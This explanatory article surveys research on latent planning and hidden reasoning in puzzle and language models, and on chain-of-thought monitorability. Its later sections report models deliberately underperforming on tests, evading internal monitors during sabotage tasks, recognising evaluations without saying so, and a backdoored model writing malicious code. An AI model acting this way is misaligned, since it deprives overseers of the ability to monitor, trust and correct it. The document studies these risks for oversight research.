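With 16 features on Sudoku, the most active ones mattered about one point more than random ones. With 32 or more, there was no reliable difference. Training a model with a longer gradient made the losses on Sudoku much larger, but they were nearly identical for the most active features (29.64 points) and random ones (29.63). Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM's computation is spread across the whole state, not concentrated in a few features.

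A simpler explanation for the matching losses may be that the autoencoder rebuilds the state imperfectly, which can do harm whichever features the researchers remove. Of the 2,048 features in the dictionary they analysed, 1,799 were active less than 0.1% of the time, if at all. A random set of 50 would contain about 44 of these, so removing it should have been almost harmless. If the random sets came from the whole dictionary, imperfect rebuilding probably caused much of the damage. The researchers could measure this damage by rebuilding the state without removing any features.

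### Does the high level work on a larger scale?

A high-level planner might be expected to deal with whole routes or regions while the low level deals with single cells. To test this, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, added noise to the state at one cell and measured how much of the resulting change stayed nearby. They counted a change as nearby if it was within one step along the path in a maze, in the same 3 × 3 box in a Sudoku, or in the same coloured object in ARC-AGI.

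In every comparison, changes to the high-level state were at least as local as changes to the low-level state. The difference was largest for TRM on mazes, where 58% of the change stayed nearby at the high level and 3.2% at the low level. Chance would give 2.6%. The change then spread widely as the model ran more cycles. Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that the high-level state writes local information, which repeated updates can combine into a larger structure.

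The nearby area in these measurements includes the disturbed cell itself, so a state that mostly keeps its old values will look local. The researchers also calculated the effect of tiny changes and found the opposite order for HRM on mazes and Sudoku, with the low-level state more local. They treat the noise experiments as the stronger causal evidence.

Shen and colleagues found a similar division in their shared network's attention. Low-level updates attended more to nearby cells, while high-level updates looked further across the grid. In Sudoku, "nearby" here means the 20 cells that share a row, column or box with a given cell. The researchers then restricted attention in the trained models, leaving the last high-level update of each cycle alone, and measured the percentage of puzzles solved:

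| Restriction | Sudoku | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 71.0 |
| Low level sees only nearby cells | 12.8 | 1.6 |
| Low level can't see nearby cells | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| High level sees only nearby cells | 51.2 | 55.4 |
| High level can't see nearby cells | 0.8 | 68.5 |

In Sudoku, the high-level updates depend mostly on nearby cells, while in mazes they benefit from information about a wider area. This difference suits the puzzles, since Sudoku's rules connect each cell to a fixed set of others, but a path has to join up across the whole maze. Using distant information doesn't show that the high level is planning, though, because correcting a draft path may also require it.

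### A draft answer or a plan?

The evidence suggests that the model holds a draft answer and corrects it, sometimes gradually and sometimes suddenly. In Sudoku the draft is in the high-level state, but in HRM's mazes it seems to stay in the low-level state until the final output. The high-level state does contain information beyond the grid, which HRM uses to estimate whether its answer is right and decide whether to halt, but that estimate isn't a subgoal.

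A plan could still be present, since most of these experiments tested for properties of the current grid rather than for what the model would do next. Rodrigues and Kang came closest to testing for the next move when they checked whether any autoencoder feature tracked cells with only one possible digit, which a person would probably fill in next. Those cells were not the best match for any of the 14 most specialised features they list.

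A better test would separate the plan from the draft. Researchers could run a model several times on the same Sudoku with a little noise, as Sghaier and colleagues did with TRM, and look for two runs that reach the same grid but then change different boxes. They could swap the two runs' high-level states at that point. The swap should make little difference if the state contains only the draft. If it contains a subgoal, each run should change the box that the other was about to change, and both should still be able to reach the puzzle's only solution.

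## Can hidden plans in language models be read?

The puzzle models produce a whole grid after every segment, so researchers can decode a draft even when they find no plan behind it. An ordinary language model produces only one token per step, which gives researchers less to decode. If the model has already chosen the word that will end a line of verse, that choice stays in its hidden states until it writes the word. Rhyming couplets have become a common test of planning because the rhyme word appears a few tokens later and shows whether an early reading of the hidden states was right.

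### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers had used a network similar to a sparse autoencoder to split the model's hidden states into features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

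When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed along with the rhyme, as Hanna and Ameisen's standard for a plan requires. When the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method misses some plans.

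Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't examine in the same way. Later studies have therefore used open models.

### Predicting a response before it starts

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of planning in many kinds of response, not just rhymes. They trained small probes on a model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted, better than chance, the length of the response, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal in a story, the multiple-choice answer the model would give after an explanation, and whether an answer would be correct. They also worked, though less accurately, on other datasets for the same task.

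Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt. But a probe could make many of these predictions from the type of request. An essay question leads to a longer answer than a question about a capital city, and a hard maths problem takes more steps than an easy one. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although counting in twos requires no plan. Correct predictions of the animal in a story are harder to explain this way, but they are still only evidence of a correlation.

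*Where's the Plan?* shows how misleading a probe can be. The researchers trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the hidden state at the line break. In the largest models they tested from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the probes did much better at the line break than a word later, so information about the rhyme was concentrated there. The researchers then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, but in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did.

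A probe could read information about the rhyme at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma used the information there. The other two relied on the last word of the first line, and replacing the hidden state at that word changed their rhymes. The probe may have succeeded in those two models only because the line break attends to the word before it and picks up a copy of the information that the model doesn't use later.

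The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, whose rates ranged from 40% to 90%. But the researchers also traced how the information moves through Gemma. Around layer 30, a few attention heads (the units that carry out a layer's attention step) copy it from the last word to the line break. Changing only what five of these heads copied switched the rhyme 57% of the time, nearly as often as replacing the whole state.

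### How common is planning?

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called implicit planning "a universal mechanism". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* concludes that planning is not universal. Much of the disagreement arises because the two papers use different tests.

To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", for example, Maar and colleagues average a model's hidden states over many lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtract the average over lines that rhyme with "sick". They multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it to the hidden state of a new line that rhymes with "sick". In most models, the second line then rhymed with "pain" about as often as the model normally produced a rhyme. Adding the difference at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in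 Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. This agrees with the results of *Where's the Plan?*.

The words before a rhyme are better evidence of a plan than the rhyme itself. Changing the model's state at the last word of the first line may only change the sound it retrieves when it picks the rhyme. In one couplet, the change turned Gemma 2 9B's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word from couplets like this, then had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the result matched the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line had helped to prepare for it.

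Hanna and Ameisen got a less positive result with Qwen3. Changing the rhyme features gave the second line the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets for the larger models, and the words before the rhyme changed too. But with the same features still switched on, the model produced the new rhyme just as often after the original wording, so the new words didn't make the rhyme more likely.

Their test kept the first line and the intervention in place, which could hide a small effect of the wording. Maar and colleagues removed both. Both studies also found that much of the preparation happens late in the line. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads that carry the rhyme usually affected predictions only towards the end of the line, and Hanna and Ameisen found features in Qwen3 that set up short phrases such as "in the night". Many models probably prepare the last few words of a line, while few organise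 the whole line around its ending.

Even very short plans depend on model size. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters chose "an" correctly over 80% of the time, while the two smallest versions always chose "a". The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed, but they improved when Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the models' features for the coming noun by five. Those models had begun to plan the noun, but too weakly to change the article.

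Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and its features for "habit" affected only the last word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* calls this improvisation. The same model did plan in some Python problems. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active eight tokens before the model wrote "1", when it wrote the comma that begins the sorting instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

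### Reading the words a model is ready to say

A probe can find only the property that researchers trained it to find. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study from Anthropic, introduces a more general method, the Jacobian lens, which turns a hidden state into a ranked list of words.

Like the older logit lens, it uses the model's output layer. The logit lens works poorly in early layers, which encode information differently from the last one, and the new method corrects for the difference. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the hidden state would affect the final layer's states at the same position and at later ones. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives a matrix J. For a hidden state h, the lens then calculates:

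word probabilities = softmax( W × norm( J × h ) )

W is the output layer's matrix, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked words are those that h tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

Averaging a state's effects over many texts helps separate the concept it represents from how the model uses that concept in any one text. A state that represents a spider might make "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "web" more likely in a question about homes. Over many texts, these uses matter less, and the state's tendency to make the word "spider" more likely remains.

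The researchers tested the lens's readings by changing the model's internal state. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how much of the state lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

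The lens can also show several subgoals in order. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers, although Opus 4.5 wrote only 49.

The study also tests a couplet whose first line is "The soldier marched into the night". The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but it is a single example, and the only other word that changed was "coming", just before the rhyme.

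### What lies outside the readable part

The researchers call the readable part of a hidden state the J-space. They define it as the part that can be reproduced by adding together a few word directions, typically no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

That small part has a large effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, the model thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split the representation of each item into a part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variation, and a remainder. When they swapped the J-space part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in neuroscience. In that theory, information becomes consciously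 accessible when many processes in the brain can use it. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

Other tasks use information that the lens can't find. In one experiment, Claude read a passage with lines of a fixed width and did one of three tasks that depend on the number of characters in a line. The researchers swapped every count in the forties for one in the sixties:

| Task | Did the lens show the count? | Effect of the swap |
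|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage, breaking lines in the right place | No | None |
| State the count | Yes | "46" became "65" |
| Give the first letter of the count | Yes | "F" became "S" |

In the first task, the model broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. It did so without using the readable part of its state. Results were similar across 11 passages.

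The lens can also show information that a task doesn't use. When the model was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings in every task. When the task was to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. So even a reading that a causal intervention has confirmed in one task may be irrelevant in another.

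The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unstated middle step, but hardly changed on multiple-choice tests or on finding answers in a passage. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This suggests written steps can replace some of the intermediate results that the model would otherwise hold in the J-space.

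The lens is seriously limited for reading longer plans because it gives an unordered list of single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear, but the list doesn't show how they are related, and a plan to do one thing before another could look the same as its reverse. Readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers can't make sense of some later ones.

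They consider the lens useful for monitoring but don't claim it is sufficient. A harmful behaviour that training had made routine might bypass the J-space, as line breaking does. The main experiments also used only Anthropic's models, though *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Hidden reasoning that was never text

A lens based on words can work on ordinary models because they learn to turn their hidden states into words. Coconut's continuous thoughts are less likely to resemble words. Hao and colleagues still decoded some of them into words that may describe what the thoughts contain. But those words can't explain Coconut's high score on ProsQA, because pause tokens did almost as well.

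*Learn Your Own Thoughts*, by contrast, reports an intervention but no translation. A convincing reading of a hidden plan requires both on the same hidden state.

Some designs make hidden reasoning readable from the start, but this often has drawbacks. The simplest planning tokens name an arithmetic operation, so anyone can check whether a "subtraction" token matches the line that follows it. But this scheme lowered the larger Llama 2 model's accuracy, while unnamed learned types raised it. Learned codes are harder to read because researchers have to work out what each one does, for example by removing it, as Yu and colleagues did.

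With a fixed text decoder such as SONAR's, researchers can check a decoded sentence by encoding it again and comparing the new vector with the original. But the decoder can produce a fluent sentence even from a vector that doesn't correspond to any sensible one, as it did with a vector halfway between those of two restaurant reviews. Readability also involved a trade-off here, since SONAR-LLM wrote worse stories than an ordinary model.

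Researchers can also train a decoder alongside the hidden steps, as *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* does. During training, they can compare the decoded words with the original reasoning, but a new problem has no original reasoning to compare against. The decoded steps could be a good solution without being the steps that led to the model's answer.

### Describing a hidden state in sentences

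Other methods translate an existing model's hidden states into whole sentences, and the Anthropic study describes three. One inserts a hidden state into a prompt and has the same model describe it. Another trains a second model to answer questions about hidden states. The third, a natural-language autoencoder, trains one network to describe a state in words and another to rebuild the state from those words alone.

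These methods don't change the original model, so they require extra computation but don't reduce its accuracy. They can describe relations between concepts, which the Jacobian lens can't, but according to the study they are more likely to confabulate descriptions that have no basis in the hidden state.

The usual checks don't rule this out. Suppose a second model is given a hidden state from a model working on the problem about Chenny, Alyana and Anne, and outputs "Alyana is 6" as a description of what the state contains. The second model may have recovered the ages from the state and done the subtraction itself, even if the first model never did. The description would then be wrong about the hidden state even though Alyana is 6. An autoencoder's descriptions have to contain enough information to rebuild the state, but training could give ordinary words a different meaning for its two networks.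 A reader could then misunderstand a description even though the second network can use it to rebuild the state accurately.

Researchers can test the report about Alyana by changing the part of the state that supposedly holds the 6 so that it holds a 7. If the model then gives Anne's age as 9, the report was right about something the model uses. If the answer stays at 8, the model may have another copy of the number, or the report may be wrong.

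The alternative is to plant something in the model and see whether the method finds it. Anthropic's researchers did this with the Jacobian lens, which showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. Such signs appeared at the start of responses even when the model's behaviour looked normal. This is good evidence that the lens can find an intention the text doesn't reveal, but in this case the researchers knew there was one to find.

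## What is lost when subgoals are no longer text?

Subgoals are harder to read, change and check when they exist only as patterns in an agent's hidden states. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free space on a server, and the agent writes, "Delete the backups from before June," before running any command. An engineer can read this subgoal in time to change "June" to "January" or forbid the deletion. The company can also log the sentence, pass it to another agent, or later compare it with the list of deleted files.

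| Use of a written subgoal | Equivalent for a latent plan today |
|---|---|
| Read it before the action | Partial: lenses and probes recover some words and properties |
| Correct it | Partial: researchers can change hidden states, with mixed success |
| Refuse it | Weak: a monitor can usually block only the action |
| Log it | Easy to store, hard to interpret later |
| Hand it to another agent | Only if both models use compatible vectors |
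| Compare it with what was done | Only after decoding, which adds its own errors |

The Jacobian lens might show "delete", "backups" and "June" before the agent acts, but not whether the agent will delete backups from before June or after it. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) notes that earlier latent reasoning methods offer limited ways to inspect intermediate states.

Correcting a hidden state sometimes works, as it did when Anthropic's researchers swapped one unstated concept for another, but Kobayashi and colleagues could steer their simulated ant only weakly. Engineers also have to run the model to find out what an edited vector means, whereas they can simply read an edited sentence.

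A person or monitor can refuse a plan only if they see it before the agent acts. A latent plan can form and turn into a command within a single pass through the network, so they have only the command to judge. The same deletion command could be routine maintenance or an attempt to destroy evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

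Saving one layer's hidden states over 10,000 tokens, at 4,096 16-bit numbers per token, takes only about 82 megabytes, but making sense of them after something has gone wrong is difficult. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they left written reasoning behind, and much of what is known about the incident comes from that reasoning, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability.

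Any person or model that reads English can act on a written subgoal, but a vector is useful only to a network that has learned to use it. Some methods have an assistant model produce vectors for a second model to reason with. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) warns that the assistant's vectors may not fit the second model's embedding space.

Comparing a model's plan with its actions can reveal dishonesty. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a model that listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five answers and deliberately made two of them wrong. The article presents this as a sign that written reasoning has become unreliable, but the reasoning also exposed the deception. If researchers had decoded the ten answers from a hidden state instead, the mismatch might just have been a decoding error.

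### How much information fits in a vector?

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 words carries at most log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much.

Neither limit describes normal use. A token carries the full 16.6 bits only if all words are equally likely, but most words are partly predictable. OLMo's perplexity of 11.46 in Cornille and colleagues' experiment equals about 3.5 bits per token.

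The usable information in a vector is probably much further below its limit. Changing one number from 0.5001 to 0.5002 is unlikely to affect what the network does next, so many of the stored bits make no difference. The numbers also tend to vary together. For example, HRM's high-level state has 512 numbers per cell but a participation ratio of only about 90. And training rewards only information that improves the network's output, which gives no incentive to use the remaining capacity.

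Suppose that later layers can distinguish four levels along each of 100 directions. Each direction then carries 2 bits and the whole vector carries 200, which is 0.3% of the bits used to store it. These figures are invented, and the true ones are uncertain, but 200 bits would still equal the most that 12 tokens can carry.

This gap matters for performance because a model must choose one token when it writes. In the problem about Chenny, a model that is unsure whether Alyana is younger or older might give 6 a probability of 70% and 14 a probability of 30%. Once it writes "6", the next step starts from that number, while a vector could pass on both possibilities. The gap also matters for oversight because a short description of the vector could leave out most of what the model will use.

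The hidden states of ordinary models already hold more information than their text, but a calculation with more dependent steps than the network has layers must still pass through at least one written token. Feeding vectors back to the first layer removes this requirement.

### The case for keeping text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives this limit as one of two reasons why monitoring works. Transformers have to write down their reasoning on difficult tasks, and they struggle to leave information out even when instructed to.

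A few months earlier, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations had argued for preserving readable reasoning. They describe monitoring this reasoning as imperfect but promising, and recommend using it alongside other safety methods. They also warn that monitoring may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. In his talk, Korbak lists four threats: drift away from legible English, training pressure on the reasoning itself, indirect effects of other training, and a shift to latent reasoning.

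Training pressure is a threat because a model penalised for writing down a bad plan could learn to follow the plan without writing it. OpenAI therefore tries to reward only the outcome and leave the reasoning unsupervised, according to an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). The company hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users, mainly to protect that reasoning from this pressure. Reasoning can be readable without being public, but outsiders then depend on the developer to read it.

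*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separately measures legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is how much of the necessary reasoning is there. The subgoal "Delete the backups from before June" is legible, but it has poor coverage if the agent chose June for a reason it never mentions.

### Reasoning that leaves things out

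A common objection to relying on written reasoning is that it can omit some of what the model represents internally. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it in a scenario in which it could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model refused on ethical grounds and never wrote that the situation might be a test. But a natural-language autoencoder, which describes hidden states in words, produced the description "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

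Anthropic applied the same method to 16 evaluations. The Decoder reports that in 10 of them, the method detected signs more than 5% of the time that the model recognised it was being tested, but in most of the evaluations the written reasoning hardly ever mentioned a test. Some of the method's descriptions may be confabulated, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a model can take something important into account without writing it down.

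The text can affect what a model does, though. When OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research removed remarks about being tested from models' reasoning, the models took more covert actions, and adding such remarks led to fewer. A model's good behaviour in a test may therefore depend on its recognising the test.

Monitoring can be useful even if the text is incomplete, because a monitor doesn't need a full record of the computation. It needs only enough evidence to identify a problem. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that reading the reasoning of current models is effective for detecting misbehaviour. OpenAI has also caught misbehaviour this way while training a new model, according to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

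Even a monitor that misses most attempts can be valuable if an agent keeps trying. If the monitor has a 40% chance of catching each of ten forbidden actions, its chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%, assuming the misses are independent. But if the agent always leaves out the same kind of motive, the monitor may be no more likely to catch it in ten attempts than in one.

### What OpenAI reported about Astra

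In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it show less of its thinking. The technique is recurrent depth, which means looping some of the model's layers.

Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, Hashim reports. If, for illustration, GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra had 240, a calculation with 1,000 dependent steps would have to pass through at least eight written tokens in GPT-4 and four in Astra. Astra can't reason indefinitely without writing, but it may be able to do more reasoning between tokens.

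OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own tests, a larger change than this limited increase in depth might suggest. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

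The South Korean broadcaster SBS reports in *인간이 읽을 수 없는 지능이 나타났다* ("Intelligence that humans can't read has appeared") that Astra often writes much less reasoning than Sol, or none at all. This may not explain the whole decline in monitorability, because Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths, according to the system card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

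Other measurements suggest that the two reasons Korbak gave for monitoring are weakening. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described poor control as reassuring. Six months later, Astra scored 60.9% for control, compared with 16.1% for Sol, according to Forkast. In an independent test cited by Understanding AI, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without written reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model succeeded half the time, for example, Astra would succeed about 90% of the time.

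OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. OpenAI also found no evidence of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text, so the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But a lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't make up for weaker monitoring if developers need monitoring to find out how often a model misbehaves.

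### Is the architecture to blame?

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gives three reasons why he expects monitoring to become harder even if architectures don't change: reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything.

OpenAI's later paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), co-written by Pachocki, gives architecture a larger role. It finds that better pretraining and some architectural changes both improve models' ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that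 models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

None of this establishes how much of Astra's decline comes from recurrent depth. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats it as an open question whether looped layers are connected to hidden reasoning at all. To separate the causes, OpenAI could train two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without, and compare how much their written reasoning reveals.

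Some critics worry more about the precedent than about Astra itself. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports their fear that other companies will adopt loops and extend them until the reasoning is completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki was also a co-author and that the paper had asked developers to report changes of this kind.

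The disagreement also exists within OpenAI. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak and Balesni, who had been pushing for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitoring. The researchers believe their advocacy was connected to their dismissal. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns, Understanding AI reports.

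OpenAI still describes monitorability as a core research goal, and Pachocki wants to combine written reasoning with monitors that read a network's internal states. On 22 November, he proposed that developers agree not to exceed common limits until they reach a monitoring milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. The limits would depend partly on how well models predict text. No other developer had publicly agreed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

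### What text costs

The complaint that written reasoning takes a lot of computation has some merit. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system that wrote about 2,840 tokens of reasoning for each case. Its developers replaced them with 10 latent tokens and got recommendations of similar quality.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) introduces FLaRe, which produces latent thoughts by gradually removing noise, and compares it and two older methods with written reasoning. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) introduces LOTUS, which loops a Transformer instead. The table compares each method with the written-reasoning result reported in the same paper.

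| Method | Result compared with written reasoning | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| CODI | 94% of its accuracy | Answers 2.0 times as fast |
| PCCoT | 91% of its accuracy | Answers 3.9 times as fast |
| FLaRe | 97% of its accuracy | Answers 3.9 times as fast |
| LOTUS, replacing maths expressions | About equal accuracy | Thinking phase 2.5 times as fast |
| LOTUS, replacing full sentences | About equal accuracy | Thinking phase 6.9 times as fast |
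| RecGPT-V3 | 0.346 against 0.351 on one measure, 0.065 against 0.064 on another | 71% on identical hardware |

Most of these methods lose a little accuracy and save a lot of time. LOTUS matches written reasoning on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter model, but the paper finds that earlier latent methods fall further behind as models grow. It also says that latent methods already match written reasoning on small models such as GPT-2. This overstates Coconut's performance, which was well below that of written reasoning on GSM8K.

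The number of tokens saved can exaggerate the benefit. RecGPT-V3 cut its output by 96%, from 2,840 tokens to 122, but the overall saving was 71%. FLaRe's speed was measured on one processor answering one question at a time, so the gain might differ for a service that handles many requests at once.

None of these comparisons gives both kinds of reasoning the same amount of computation. The closest evidence counts against latent reasoning, because giving Coconut more thoughts removed most of its speed advantage without making it more accurate. The newer methods might use extra computation better, but the table doesn't show whether they do.

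Loops can also save computation. Kahn reports that looped Transformers have matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The saving depends heavily on which models are compared, because running one layer twice takes as much work as running two different layers once. When Huang and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation, the standard Transformer did better on most tests.

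Developers also have a commercial reason to hide reasoning. Competitors can train smaller models on the written reasoning of larger ones, which is useful to them for the same reason it is useful to safety monitors. Kahn notes that obscuring part of the reasoning makes this training harder.

Developers still have reasons to keep some text. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people reasoning in words. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* argues that developers can't yet train models to loop until they solve a whole problem. Each extra loop also uses computation that the model could have used to write another token.

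### Written subgoals with hidden work between them

Many recent designs mix latent and text tokens. *Thinking in Latents* (2026) describes this as an attempt to keep some control and interpretability while gaining efficiency.

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) uses text to set out steps and latent computation to carry them out. Its model passes each token through a loop twice, which worked better than looping more times, and one version also writes out its reasoning. On difficult reasoning tests, combining looping with written reasoning improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains. The paper attributes this to the text dividing the problem into steps while the loop improves the internal representation behind each step.

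In *LaTER* (2026), the model first explores a problem in its hidden states, then switches to text to check the solution and write the answer. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 70.0 | 15,730 |
| LaTER without extra training | 73.3 | 10,661 |
| LaTER with extra training | 80.0 | 33% fewer than written reasoning |

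AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the untrained method leads by the equivalent of one problem and the trained method by three. The trained method also learned from a new set of worked solutions, which may account for part of its gain.

These designs hide different things. With LaTER, a reader can check the final derivation but can't see which approaches the model considered and rejected. The model may also have settled on its answer before writing anything, in which case the text is a justification rather than a record of how it got there. The text is still useful for maths, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, but it is less useful for judging an agent's motives.

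When a model writes its subgoals as text but carries them out in its hidden states, a reader can see each subgoal but not how the model chose it or will carry it out. How much the reader learns depends on how specific the subgoal is. If the agent on the server writes only "Free 200 gigabytes" and chooses the files in its hidden states, the engineer can approve the subgoal without knowing that the agent will delete the backups. A developer could require a specific written subgoal before any action that can't be undone, and leave routine steps hidden.

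That would help only if the hidden part acts on the written subgoal. Researchers could test this in a copy of the server by changing "June" to "January" in the subgoal and letting the agent continue. If the agent still deletes the spring backups, the engineer has been approving text that doesn't control its actions.
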